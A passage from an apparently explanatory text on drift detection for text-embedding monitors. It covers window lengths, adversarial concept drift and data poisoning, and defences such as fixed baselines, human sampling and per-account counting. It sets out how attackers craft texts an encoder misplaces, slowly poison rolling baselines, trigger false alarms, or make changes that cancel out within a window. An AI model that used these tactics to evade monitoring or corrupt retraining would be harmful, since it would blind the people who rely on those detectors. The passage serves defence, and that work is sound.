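The same insensitivity can be useful. In a water network being monitored for leaks, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak because the weekly cycle cancelled out, as it does in the seven-day window described earlier.

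An attacker can also exploit the embeddings by writing harmful texts that an encoder places among ordinary ones. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift detectors assume that drift is independent of the model. But attackers adapt to the model they are trying to fool and can manipulate the drift detector too.

Other attacks cause false alarms. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how injected data can trigger one in a stable period, which may use up a team's limited labeling budget. If the system retrains automatically after an alarm, the model can also learn the wrong thing from the injected data or fail to adapt to a real change.

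A rolling baseline is especially vulnerable to poisoning because it absorbs an attacker's texts if they increase slowly enough. A fixed baseline prevents this if someone reads a sample of the texts before approving a new baseline. Counting each account once per cluster also forces the attacker to use many accounts. Neither measure stops changes that cancel out within a window. Those changes can still show up in a random sample that a person reads, because the attacker can't know which texts it will contain.
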